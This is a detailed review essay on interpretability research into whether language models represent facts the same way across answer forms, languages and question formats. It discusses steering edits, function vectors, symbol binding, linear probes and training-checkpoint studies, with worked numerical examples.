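In every row, the damage continues to the last layer. Gemma got one code question wrong in one group, so Wei and colleagues don't count its code result as confirmed. A larger test on 48 new countries supported the result for nouns. Deletion at late layers chosen in advance reduced the margin between the right and wrong continent more than random changes did, by 6.0 units in Qwen, 8.3 in Llama and 13.3 in Gemma.

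The damage begins at nearly the same layer for every form. The model may first compute the continent and then put it into the required form, or the answer may already be in its final form when it reaches the last position at that depth. Deletion can't distinguish between these explanations, because every noun question about an African country requires the same word, "Africa".

The transfer test breaks this link by fitting on one form and editing another. For an adjective question about Kenya, the edit is

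h′ = h(adjective question) + μ(Asia, nouns) − μ(Africa, nouns)

Each noun average comes from only two questions, so the step also contains any incidental differences between them. Testing on new countries makes those differences an unlikely explanation for a success. Wei and colleagues measured how far the edit moved the model's preference from "African" towards "Asian", again beyond the effect of random changes. The edit passed if the shift was positive in both validation groups and for at least two of the three country pairs in each.

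Adjectives passed in all three models, with average shifts of 15.7 in Qwen, 19.8 in Llama and 46.1 in Gemma. These shifts aren't comparable across models, but each can be compared with the effect of deletion in the same model. Deletion moves a state from the Africa point to the centre of the plane, while the noun step moves it all the way to the Asia point. If the remaining computation were linear and treated the continents symmetrically, the noun step should have twice the effect of deletion. The largest effects of deleting the adjective questions' own content were 6.3, 9.8 and 22.5, so the noun step had 2.5, 2.0 and 2.0 times the effect. The comparison is rough because the deletion peaks may come from other layers, but the noun step seems to work on adjectives about as well as one would expect of a step fitted on adjectives.

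The results for codes were different. Wei and colleagues tried six keys per model and kept only the keys with which the model answered every validation question correctly. That left five keys in Qwen, four in Llama and two in Gemma. The noun step passed for one of the five keys in Qwen and for none in Llama or Gemma.

Even the single pass may mean little, because the noun step could be raising or lowering each code word's score by a fixed amount, whatever the key. A step that favours "wug" over "dax" would then look like a success if "wug" means Asia and "dax" means Africa, and like a failure if the meanings are swapped. Over all six possible keys, the resulting effects average exactly zero, so unless they are all zero, at least one key must give a positive result.

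### Did the step change the continent or the word?

Wei and colleagues made the transfers at layer 34 of 36 in Qwen, layer 33 of 34 in Gemma and layer 28 of 28 in Llama. Very little computation remains at those depths. In Llama there is none, apart from a final rescaling and the output matrix. Ignoring the rescaling, a step s changes the preference for "Asian" over "African" by

s · [γ(Asian) − γ(African)]

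where γ(y) is the output matrix's row for token y. Related words tend to have related rows. Suppose each row is roughly a continent part (a for Africa, b for Asia) plus a part for the word class (n for nouns, j for adjectives):

γ(Africa) ≈ a + n,  γ(African) ≈ a + j

γ(Asia) ≈ b + n,  γ(Asian) ≈ b + j

Then γ(Asian) − γ(African) and γ(Asia) − γ(Africa) both approximately equal b − a. Any step that makes "Asia" more likely than "Africa" also makes "Asian" more likely than "African", by about the same amount. The transfer to adjectives could therefore succeed purely because the words have similar rows, even if no part of the model represented the continent independently of its names.

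The rows for "dax" and "wug" have no such connection to "Africa" and "Asia", and Llama can't use the key again after its last layer. The transfer to codes was therefore very unlikely to work in Llama, regardless of how the model represents continents in earlier layers. Qwen had two layers left and Gemma had one, which gave them limited opportunity to use the key. We would expect both the successes and the failures if the model had already turned the state into words.

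Llama's result is further complicated because the original records contain the last layer's states after the final rescaling, while the edits are made before it. If the transfer used those records, the step was in slightly the wrong coordinates.

The scoring also compares "African" only with "Asian", so an edit that made the model prefer the noun "Asia" could still count as a success. Adding the nouns as candidates would be easy.

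The samples are also very small. Each validation group has six questions, or three pairs of countries, so the adjective result is based on six pairs per model. The agreement among three models helps, but it doesn't resolve the problem with the layers, which affects all three.

The same experiment at an earlier layer would be much more informative. The deletion results suggest where to look, since the content plane already affects answers with 9 layers to go in Qwen, 14 in Llama and 16 in Gemma. Different accounts of the middle layers predict different outcomes there:

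| What the middle layers hold | Noun step applied to adjectives | Noun step applied to codes |
|---|---|---|
| The continent, in the same way for every form | works | works, then stops working near the output |
| The word the model is about to produce | works, because the words are alike | fails at every layer |
| The continent, in a different way for each form | fails, then works near the output | fails at every layer |

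The code-word column is the decisive test of a shared representation, because "Africa" and "dax" aren't similar as words. If the noun step fails on code questions, the reason might be that later layers retrieve the continent again from "Kenya" and undo the edit. That explanation would be much less likely if a step fitted on code questions succeeded at the same layer.

### Changing the language instead

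A translated name falls between an adjective and a code word. The Chinese name for Africa looks nothing like "Africa", but a multilingual model has seen it many times and doesn't need a key to interpret it.

Much of the work on this began with *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), which studied Llama 2 models on translation and sentence-completion tasks. It used the *logit lens*, which scores a model's intermediate states against its vocabulary. The middle layers tended to favour English words even when the answer had to be in another language, switching to that language only towards the final layers.

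The logit lens can only describe a state using words in the vocabulary. If most of the training text was English, a state for the concept of a capital city or a continent might belong to no language and still lie closest to English words. English words in the logit lens's output therefore don't show that the model processes the fact in English and then translates it.

*Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7% English, with BLOOM, a 560-million-parameter multilingual model whose training text was 31.3% English. For questions in Chinese, the logit lens showed mostly English in Llama's middle and upper layers, and a mixture of English, French, Spanish, German and other languages in BLOOM's. Wang and colleagues infer that each model has its own concept space, which needn't coincide with any language. The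 mixture is hard to interpret in detail, because a name such as "Ottawa" is spelled the same in several of these languages.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, intervened instead of only reading. In one experiment they took a prompt that asks for a German word in Italian and a second prompt that asks for a different French word in Chinese. They copied the last-position state from the first run into the second, one layer at a time, over 200 pairs of prompts. The output then indicates what the copied state carried:

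- the French word's meaning in Chinese: neither the concept nor the language
- the French word's meaning in Italian: only the language
- the German word's meaning in Chinese: only the concept
- the German word's meaning in Italian: both

Even patching a whole state can separate the output language from the concept if they reach the last position at different layers, because a patch made between those layers carries only one of them. Dumas and colleagues report that they could use patching to change either one without changing the other.

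In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a similar division in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They broke the model's activity into features and examined prompts that ask for the opposite of "small" in different languages. Within the model, they could separately swap the operation ("opposite" for "synonym"), the operand ("small" for "hot") and the language. Features shared across languages were most common in the middle layers, while features specific to one language were more common near the input and output.

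A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* notes that the synonym swap needed about four times the activation, and that such thresholds were consistent across languages. This consistency would be expected if the languages share the same features. Fourfold activation is also well outside normal operation, so the result is better evidence of what the features can do than of how much the model usually relies on them.

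Neither intervention study required the model to recall much about the world. The translation prompts already contained the concept in another language, and knowing the opposite of "small" is a matter of vocabulary. The studies are good evidence that a model can handle a word's meaning and its language separately, but they don't show whether it can recall Canada's capital equally well in every language.

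### The same question, different answers

A model that can give a fact in one language often can't give it in another. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) tested two 7-billion-parameter models on 2,039 multiple-choice questions in 12 languages. The weaker group of languages was Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili.

| Model | Correct, nine stronger languages | Correct, three weaker languages | Facts correct in all 12 |
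|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 46.7% | 37.5% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54.2% | 42.3% | 5.3% |

The figures in the last column have to be low to some extent, because a fact counts only if the model gets it right even in its worst language. A rough calculation gives a fairer comparison. With four options, a model that has learned a share k of the facts and guesses the rest scores k + (1 − k)/4. OLMo's score of 37.5% corresponds to k of about 17%, and Qwen's 42.3% to about 23%. If all 12 languages shared one stock of facts, with less of it accessible in the weaker languages, the models could be right in every language for up to those shares of facts. The real figures are a tenth of that for OLMo and a quarter for Qwen, so the models must be missing different facts in different languages.

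The options include the right name, so these failures can't be due only to difficulty producing a foreign word. Studies of open-ended questions can show at which layer the answers diverge.

Wang and colleagues tested 2,619 facts, in 12 languages for Llama 2 and seven for BLOOM. They compared the last-position state for each English question with the state for the same question in another language. The cosine similarity rose to about 0.8 in the middle layers. States from one model can be similar for reasons unrelated to the fact, so they also compared questions with the same relation but different subjects (the capitals of Canada and Spain), and questions with different relations.

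In both models, similarity between different relations fell at around layer 9. Similarity between different subjects began to fall at layer 12 in Llama and layer 15 in BLOOM, while similarity between versions of the same fact in two languages stayed high until layer 28 of 32 in Llama and layer 19 in BLOOM. Between those layers, the states are close at least partly because they concern the same fact. They still carry information about language, since linear probes in other models could identify a text's language at nearly every layer.

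The logit lens results changed at the same depths. Up to layer 28 in Llama and layer 19 in BLOOM, the right answer rose in the rankings both in English and in the language of the question. After that, the English word fell while the word in the question's language kept rising. When the model's final answer was wrong, the right answer had usually risen in the middle layers too, but a wrong word overtook it near the end. For example, when asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, Llama 2 favoured "Ottawa" in the middle layers but answered with the Chinese name for Toronto.

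To test whether the last layers were causing wrong answers, Wang and colleagues bypassed them. For each language, they fitted a linear map from the state at layer 30 in Llama, or layer 21 in BLOOM, to the final state, using up to 25 correctly answered questions per relation. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM. The evaluation included the questions used for fitting, but the models already answered those correctly, so those questions can't account for the gains. Evidently, some right answers could still be recovered from the earlier layer even when the model's own output was wrong.

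### How much of the problem is conversion?

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, found a similar sequence in Llama 3.2 3B for facts from ten relations. The English answer began to rise at around layer 10 and was on average the top word at layer 21, before the word in the question's language replaced it in the last layers. But the model answered only 21.3% of questions correctly, and most of its errors looked different from those in Wang and colleagues' examples. In 21.7% of the wrong answers, the right English word reached the top but the model failed to convert it into the question's language. In the other 78.3%, the right English word never reached the top.

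The two studies selected different questions. Wang and colleagues looked for facts that the model gets right in English and wrong in another language, which excludes facts it never learned. Lu and colleagues counted every error, so some of their 78.3% may involve facts that a 3-billion-parameter model never learned. The share of conversion failures depends on how a study selects its questions as much as on the models.

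Lu and colleagues also tested whether the failed conversions were due to missing vocabulary. When they asked the model to translate the English answers, it got 56.1% right. Translation and recall both used the feed-forward parts of the last six layers, but the average cosine similarity between their neuron activations was only 0.5. They then subtracted the average layer 21 state for factual questions from the average for translation prompts, and added the difference during recall. Among questions for which the model had found the right English answer, the share with a correct final answer rose from 39.6% to 67.7%.

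That vector is an average over all the facts and languages in the fitting data, so it can't supply the Japanese word for Buddhism. It seems to strengthen a conversion that the model can already perform. Lu and colleagues tested only one model, and putting five worked examples in the prompt worked better than their interventions.

A shared middle stage and an unreliable last step are perfectly compatible. Suppose the score of a Chinese city name is

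score = g × (support from the shared middle stage) + (support from Chinese word associations)

where g is the strength of the conversion. These numbers are invented for illustration:

| | Ottawa | Toronto |
|---|---|---|
| Support from the middle stage | 3 | 1 |
| Support from Chinese word associations | 0.5 | 2 |
| Score if g = 1 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Score if g = 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

The middle stage favours Ottawa in both cases. With full conversion the model answers correctly, but at half strength the association between Canada and Toronto leads it to answer Toronto. In English, the same middle stage could easily lead to the right answer, because the conversion is stronger or the misleading association is weaker. Raising g corrects the Chinese answer without adding any knowledge, which is roughly how Lu and colleagues' vector appears to work.

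In this example, a probe could find the content in the middle of the network in every language, and an intervention there could change it independently of the language. The output would still depend on the particular pairing of fact and language, because the model's weights have to link Ottawa to its name in each language, and some of these links are weaker than others.

Practice at translating didn't consistently help models give correct facts across languages, as it should have if poor translation were the whole problem. Von Rad and colleagues continued training OLMo and Qwen on 235.5 million tokens of parallel text, mostly translated talks. The share of facts correct in all 12 languages rose by 1.1 points in OLMo and fell by 1.4 in Qwen. On open questions from Wang and colleagues' data set, accuracy in the languages used for training fell by 7.5 points in OLMo and 8.8 in Qwen. Training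 on talks may have made the models worse at answering questions in general. And if recall and translation use partly different neurons, as Lu and colleagues found, practice at one needn't improve the other.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers worked better. Von Rad and colleagues trained Qwen this way on multiple-choice facts in all 12 languages, and its accuracy on open questions rose by 9.4 points in those languages and 8.2 points in ten others. They had removed facts from the test that overlapped with the training data. The gain in untrained languages suggests that the model got better at accessing facts it already had, but the scores alone don't show whether it improved at recalling facts or converting them.

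The work on languages also suggests which layers to edit when repeating the experiment with nouns, adjectives and codes. In Llama 3.2 3B, Lu and colleagues found that the English answer peaks at around layer 21 and that most of the conversion happens in the remaining layers. Wei and colleagues edited an instruction-trained version of the same model after layer 28, by which point any conversion was over, although deleting the content plane had affected noun answers from layer 14. An edit between layers 14 and 21 would probably come before the conversion. If a step fitted on nouns could swap "dax" for "wug" there, similarity between words would no longer explain the swap.

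## What carries over between open questions and multiple choice

A multiple-choice letter, like the code words in Wei and colleagues' experiment, gets its meaning from the prompt. "B" doesn't suggest Africa until the prompt lists "B. Africa" as an option. So if a model uses the same internal components for open questions and multiple choice, the reason can't be that the answers are similar words.

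But the comparison changes both the question format and the answer format. The model answers with a letter instead of a name, and the prompt now contains the right name, so the model can pick it from a list instead of recalling it.

### Function vectors

Much of the research on this uses prompts that teach a task by example. Given "hot: cold, big: small, clean:", a model will usually continue with "dirty", although the prompt never mentions opposites. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the attention heads that carry information about the task (here, "give the opposite") to the last position in the prompt.

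For each task t, they recorded every head's average output at that position, ā(j, t) for head j. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated anything, and replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts. The head's causal effect is the resulting gain in the probability of the right answer:

effect(j) = P(right answer | shuffled prompt, head j set to ā(j, t)) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt)

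They averaged this over tasks and prompts. GPT-J has 448 heads, and they kept the ten with the largest effect. The *function vector* for a task is the sum of those heads' average outputs:

v(t) = Σ ā(j, t)

They added v(t) to the hidden state at the last position, about a third of the way through the network. On six tasks, given only the query word, GPT-J answered correctly 5.5% of the time without the vector and 57.5% with it. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the figures were 8.2% and 83.8%. These figures include only queries the model could answer after seeing ten examples. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) finds the heads the same way but builds a separate vector from each prompt.

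One of the six tasks was to name a country's capital. The same vector serves every country, so it can't contain any particular capital's name. It acts more like the word "capital" in a question, and the model still has to retrieve the city. GPT-J continued "When you think of Netherlands," with Amsterdam when the vector was added, and with tulips, windmills and cheese when it wasn't. A function vector can therefore show whether a model represents the relation between Kenya and Africa the same way across formats, but not where it represents "Africa" itself.

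The vectors also contain information about the kind of word to produce. When they were scored against the vocabulary, the capitals vector gave high scores to Moscow, Bangkok and Paris, and the past-tense vector gave high scores to past-tense verbs. Todd and colleagues then built substitute vectors that matched the originals only on their 100 highest-scoring tokens. The substitute reached 58.1% on capitals, compared with 83.2% for the original, but only 4.8% on opposites, compared with 48.2%. For capitals, much of the effect may come from making city names in general more likely, while the country in the prompt determines which city the model produces.

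Todd and colleagues also tested whether function vectors can be added and subtracted to produce new tasks. They took the vector for naming the capital of the first country in a list, subtracted the vector for copying the first item, and added the vector for copying the last item. The resulting vector should make GPT-J name the last country's capital. It did so 60% of the time, compared with 32% when the model was given ten examples of the task. The same arithmetic for translating the last word into French worked only 6% of the time, compared with 45% from examples. But a vector taken directly from the French task reached only 16%, so function vectors captured that task poorly even without the arithmetic.

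The vectors also worked with 20 other prompt layouts, though less consistently. These layouts changed the prefixes and separators, but none turned the task into multiple choice.

### The same relation in two question formats

Opiełka and colleagues tested both open questions and multiple choice, using seven relations: antonym, synonym, category ("apple" to "fruit"), cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural. Each relation appeared in all three formats, which were open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and English multiple choice with a bracketed letter as the answer. Each of the 21 combinations had 50 prompts. They ran the prompts on Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

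The researchers ranked the attention heads by causal effect, as Todd and colleagues had, but averaged over all three formats. They also ranked them by how well their outputs grouped by relation. They computed the cosine similarity between a head's outputs for every pair of prompts, then scored the head by the rank correlation between these similarities and a list containing 1 for each pair with the same relation and 0 for every other pair. For example, a head scores highly if its outputs for antonym prompts are similar to one another whatever the format. Summing the outputs of the top heads in the second ranking gives a *concept vector*.

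In the larger Llama model, function vectors from the same question format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, but function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular between open questions and multiple choice. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, but those from the same question format still had an average cosine similarity of 0.55, so format had some effect on them.

Function vectors from open questions and multiple choice separate at least partly because of the question format, so the separation isn't simply an effect of answering with a word or a letter. When Opiełka and colleagues removed the letters and had the model answer multiple-choice questions with the words themselves, the function vectors from multiple choice still formed their own group. An earlier study of Llama models, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson,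 2025), found that function-vector heads were especially sensitive to whether the model had to extract the answer from the prompt or generate it.

In the larger Llama, three attention heads were among the ten with the largest effect in every format. Within multiple choice, their outputs grouped by relation. But for the same relation, the vectors they added to the hidden state in multiple choice were nearly perpendicular to those they added in open questions. These tests don't show whether the model also uses different weights to recall a fact in each format.

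Most of the heads with the largest causal effect were not the ones that grouped best by relation. The table shows how many heads rank near the top on both measures.

| Model | In both top 5s | In both top 20s | In both top 50s | In both top 100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 12 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 |

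The zeros are close to what chance would produce. The smaller Llama has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of five would share only 5²/1,024, or about 0.02 heads, on average. Two random sets of 100 would share about ten, but the actual top-100 lists shared 28. Heads with a causal effect are therefore more likely than others to group by relation, even though the top five heads in the two rankings are different.

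Opiełka and colleagues then copied the average outputs of attention heads from one format to another in the larger Llama. An output taken from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right word in an English open question by as much as 0.23. In the opposite direction, the largest gain was 0.02. None of the leading concept-vector heads was among the five most effective heads in any of the six format pairings.

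An attention head's output during multiple choice can therefore help with an open question, even though it points in a very different direction from the head's usual output on open questions. The two outputs may share a small component, or the later layers may respond to both directions.

### What each kind of vector does to an answer

To compare the vectors' effects, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts with conflicting examples. One prompt alternated three pairs of English antonyms with two English words translated into French, and ended with the query "salty". Without steering, the larger Llama gave 49% probability to the start of the French word for salty and 2% to "sweet". The table shows how these probabilities changed, in percentage points, after they added an antonym vector taken from each format.

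| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English open questions | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French open questions | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The fragments "su" and "dou" begin French words for sweet, so the function vector from French questions carried the relation and the language together. The vector from multiple-choice questions mostly produced the punctuation that comes before an answer letter, and the letter A gained only one point.

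Function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the French translations almost as much as those from French prompts did. The vectors seem to carry a general signal for a foreign language, with the examples in the prompt determining which one.

With concept vectors, the prompt still determined the output language. Another test alternated Spanish antonyms with translations from Spanish into English. A concept vector taken from English questions made the Spanish antonym more likely, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive). The intervention changed the relation but not the language, as the definition of "changeable apart" requires.

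However, concept vectors usually produced smaller gains than function vectors taken from the same format as the test, and they had almost no effect on prompts without examples. They seem able to strengthen a relation already in the prompt, but not to introduce one. The "salty" example is also a favourable case, because Opiełka and colleagues chose the steering strength and number of heads using antonym prompts.

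The heads with the largest measured effect on the model's answer carry vectors that depend heavily on the format. The concept-vector heads carry format-independent representations, but finding these does not show that the model uses them to answer. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept-vector heads may detect a relation that other heads then carry out, or may be a backup, which an experiment that replaces one head at a time could easily miss.

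In a 2025 study, the concept vectors for open questions often matched the right relation even when the model answered wrongly. This doesn't mean the model had the right answer, because it can recognise that a prompt asks for opposites without knowing the opposite of a particular word. The study found no format-independent vectors for "previous" and "next", whose representations depended on familiar lists, such as weekdays, or on whether the items were letters or words.

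Most of these relations are also about vocabulary. Forming a plural or an antonym requires knowing words, but not facts about a place or person. The relation between "apple" and "fruit" is perhaps the closest to the one between Kenya and Africa. A model could have a format-independent vector for "opposite" but none for "continent of", so the experiment needs to be repeated with factual relations, such as the capitals Todd and colleagues used.

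### From an option to its letter

In a typical multiple-choice prompt, each letter comes before its option, so the hidden state at "B" in "B. Africa" can't contain the word "Africa". The model has to identify the right option and then find its letter, a step researchers call *symbol binding*.

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, traced this step in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model. They found "content gatherer" attention heads, which attend from the last position to the text of the right option and carry information about it to that position. "Correct letter" heads then use that information to attend to the matching letter and raise its score. The most prominent content gatherer was in layer 24 of 80, and the most influential correct letter head was in layer 40. Together, 32 heads and 13 feed-forward layers accounted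 for 80% of the total positive direct effect on the right letter's score.

A smaller Chinchilla model, with 7 billion parameters, couldn't match answers to their letters. It failed an artificial task that required no knowledge, only the letter of an option named in the question. On MMLU, it scored 26%, about the same as guessing, when Lieberum and colleagues compared the probabilities of the letters, and 32% when they compared the probabilities of the answer texts. Testing only the letters would therefore have missed the little knowledge it had.

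The binding step depends partly on which letters label the options. Lieberum and colleagues found that the correct-letter heads could be restricted to a three-dimensional subspace without losing performance on A, B, C and D. This subspace seemed partly to encode an option's place in the list. When they replaced the usual letters with random ones, the restricted heads recovered only a third to a half of the effect. When the labels were numbers, Chinchilla did badly even without any intervention.

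Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) studied binding in smaller open models in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*. They asked the same question twice, reordering the options so that the right answer moved from A to B. They then copied the last-position state from one run into the other. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, copying the state after layer 24 of 32 was enough to switch the answer to the other letter, and the following layers increased that letter's score.

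They also replaced A, B, C and D with unusual letters such as Q, Z, R and X. When they scored the intermediate states of the OLMo model and a small Qwen model against the vocabulary, the usual letters had higher scores than the letters in the prompt until the late layers. This result needs the same caution as the English words in Llama 2's middle layers, because a state that represents "first option" may simply lie closest to the letter A.

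To separate knowledge from the ability to match an answer to its letter, Wiegreffe and colleagues used questions that contained their own answers, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" Many models scored perfectly or almost perfectly on these but much worse on MMLU. Their MMLU errors therefore came mainly from choosing the wrong answer, rather than from a general inability to find its letter.

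More recent studies also describe separate stages. According to *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), models select an option before the prompt's request for a response and connect it to its symbol closer to the answer. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes "decision heads" that attend to the text of the options, so they resemble Chinchilla's content gatherers more than its correct letter heads. If this account is right, an intervention meant to change Africa to Asia in every format would have to come before the model binds the option to its symbol. After that step, the same edit might have to change "B" to "A" in one prompt and "B" to "D" in another.

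### When a probe and the model choose different options

A model that can bind letters may still choose the wrong option when its hidden state contains evidence for the right one. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, measured this with two linear probes on the same last-position state. They trained the *knowledge probe* to predict the correct option and the *prediction probe* to predict the option that the model picks. For a question with k options, each probe produces k scores:

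z(K) = W(K)ᵀ h + b(K)  and  z(P) = W(P)ᵀ h + b(P)

On benchmarks that mainly test stored knowledge, the knowledge probe did hardly better than the model itself. For both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the probe and the model were within 0.6 percentage points of each other on MMLU's science and social science questions, on ARC-Challenge and on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions. The gap was about three points on MMLU's humanities questions. So for most factual questions, the model's answers already reflected about as much knowledge as a linear probe could extract.

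The gaps were much larger on TruthfulQA and BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. About half of the BBQ questions don't give enough information to answer, so the correct option is "undetermined". Llama chose that option in only 13–27% of cases, while the probe chose it in 38–51%. But the probe was trained on the benchmark's correct answers and could have learned that "undetermined" is often right, so its success doesn't show that Llama had already reached that answer internally and then given a different one.

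Each probe has k weight vectors, one per answer option, and these span a subspace. Park and colleagues compared the *knowledge subspace* with the *prediction subspace*. They first subtracted the average weight vector from each probe's weights, because adding the same vector to all k doesn't change which option scores highest. This leaves at most k − 1 dimensions, or three for a question with four options. The average angle between the subspaces was 60–80° in the middle layers and close to 90° in the late ones. Random subspaces would give about 88.7°.

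The probes overlap less than one would expect given that they agree on most questions. This can happen because hidden states vary in correlated ways, so two probes with very different weights can give similar scores. The scores did remain related. A measure of similarity between the states' projections onto the two subspaces was 0.4 to 0.8, compared with at most about 0.2 for random subspaces. Training two knowledge probes on different halves of the questions would show how much of the angle is noise in the weights. Across eight benchmarks, the knowledge probe tended to disagree with the model more when the angle was larger. The rank correlation was 0.98 in Llama, but 0.62 and not statistically significant in Qwen.

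Their method, KAPPA, makes the smallest change to the state that sets the prediction scores equal to the knowledge scores:

h′ = h + W(P) [W(P)ᵀ W(P)]⁻¹ [z(K) − z(P)]

In a made-up example with two options and one score per probe, a positive score means A and a negative score means B. Suppose h = (−0.5, 3), the prediction weights are (2, 0), the knowledge weights are (0, 1), and both constants are zero. The prediction score is −1, so the model picks B, while the knowledge score is 3, which favours A. KAPPA adds (2, 0) × [3 − (−1)]/4 = (2, 0) to h. The new state is (1.5, 3), which raises the prediction score to 3 and leaves the knowledge score at 3.

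In the main experiments, Park and colleagues made much larger edits, first multiplying the knowledge scores by 30 when editing one layer and by 10 when editing several. With a factor of 30, the state in the example would move to (45, 3). The table shows accuracy when they edited six layers. GSM8k is a set of school mathematics problems, given here with answer options.

| Model and benchmark | Model's own answers | With KAPPA | Knowledge probe |
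|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 56.7% | 73.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BBQ questions on age | 59.9% | 76.8% | 89.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8k | 32.6% | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 58.8% | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, BBQ questions on age | 83.2% | 85.5% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8k | 47.8% | 49.2% | 50.3% |

The gains are good evidence that the prediction subspace affects which option the model chooses, especially in Llama, but weaker evidence that the model already had the knowledge. KAPPA writes the choice of a classifier trained on correct answers into the model's state, so it would raise accuracy even if the classifier had learned something the model never uses.

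The prediction subspace seems to represent the chosen option before the model converts it into a symbol. At the edited layers, it was 65–70° from the directions that directly score the answer symbols. In Llama, probes trained on TruthfulQA, where options are numbered 1 to 4, also had an effect on BBQ's age questions, where options are labeled A to C. They raised agreement between the model's answers and the knowledge probe's by 5.7 points. Most transfers between benchmarks worked less well.

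Park and colleagues also tried KAPPA on open questions, using Qwen and the subspaces from multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 44.2% on TruthfulQA, barely changed on BBQ's age questions, and fell from 91.6% to 90.7% on GSM8k. They conclude that the method generalises to free-form answers. But the probes' four scores stand for four listed options, and an open question has no listed options. If the TruthfulQA gain is real, it must come from something else that the edit changes, perhaps a general tendency towards cautious answers. An edit of the same size in a random direction would be a useful comparison.

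Scores can differ between formats for reasons unrelated to stored facts. On GSM8k, the unedited Qwen model got 47.8% right when choosing an option and 91.6% when answering freely, presumably because a free answer gave it room to work through the problem first.

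## Whether a fact is stored once or once for each question format

A model's attention heads can behave differently in open and multiple-choice questions and still draw on the same fact. The weights might store the link between France and Paris once for all question formats, or separately for each format. This matters for correcting or deleting a fact, because a change made through one format would affect answers in the others only if they depend on the same changed weights.

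### One record, many ways to ask

People often compare a language model to a knowledge base, a database in which every query about a fact reads the same record. According to *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026), if this comparison holds, a model that learns during training to retrieve a fact in one question format should then retrieve it in every other format it can already handle.

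Let E(x, t) be the first checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) at which the model retrieves fact x in format t. Let E(x, others) be the first at which it retrieves x in any other format, and E(t) the first at which it can handle format t in general. The prediction is

E(x, t) ≤ max[E(x, others), E(t)]

They tested it on 105 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3, using 230 facts about capitals, official languages, landmarks, company headquarters and musicians' instruments. The six formats were a plain sentence to complete, a sentence with a blank, an open question, multiple choice, a question asking for the wrong option, and a true/false check. Each format had ten wordings. They counted a fact as retrieved if the first token of the right answer had an average probability above 0.6, after a correction for guessing. They counted the model as able to handle a format once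 it retrieved 25% of the facts in that format.

In the smaller model, 1,031 fact-format pairs were usable for testing the prediction after exclusions, and 47.9% contradicted it. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo, the figure was 50.3%. These results used a threshold of 0.6. With a threshold of 0.4, the figures were 50.9% in the smaller model and 44.7% in the larger, and with a threshold of 0.8, they were 49.2% and 33.5%.

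A model that stores each fact only once could also break the prediction. Suppose it stores four facts with strengths 4, 3, 2 and 1, and retrieves a fact if the fact's strength plus the model's skill in the question format is at least 4. With a skill of 3 in open questions, it retrieves all four. With a skill of 0 in multiple choice, it retrieves only the strongest, but one fact in four is enough for multiple choice to count as a format it can handle. The other three facts then break the prediction, even though the model has stored them. It would retrieve them in multiple choice later, as its skill in that format improved.

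The correct answer may also fall below the probability threshold, even when the model has stored the fact, because the sentence can continue in other ways. "The capital city of France is" can be followed by "a" or "located", so "Paris" may get a probability below 0.6. Consistent with this, sentence completion had the lowest success rate of the six formats, with 31.9% of pairs fulfilling the prediction, compared with 72.3% for multiple choice. At the threshold of 0.8, the smaller model never reached the 25% mark for completion.

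Elhelo and colleagues also ran a test that allows for facts of different strengths and formats of different difficulty. They modelled the log probability of the right answer as

log p = average + fact effect + format effect + interaction + variation between wordings

If strength and skill add up, as in the example with four facts, the interaction is zero. In the final 7B model, the interaction explained 23% of the variance, the fact 35%, the format 3% and the wording 39%. The interaction was statistically significant at every checkpoint. Its share grew from about 4% early in training, but the format's share fell from 84% over the same period. Because the shares sum to 100%, the other shares had to rise in total.

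A nonzero interaction still doesn't require separate stores, because it depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose a model knows one fact well and another barely at all. In open questions, it gives the right answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001, a gap of 6.8 in log probability. In multiple choice with four options, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.25, a gap of only 1.3, because guessing raises the probability for the weaker fact. The interaction is the difference between the two gaps, 5.5. Correcting for guessing, as in the main analysis, doesn't remove it. The correction turns 0.25 into zero, and the small constant that keeps the logarithm finite then produces a gap of about 16, so the interaction is larger and has the opposite sign. Reversals, where the model knows fact A better than fact B in one format and B better than A in another, would be more convincing evidence of separate stores.

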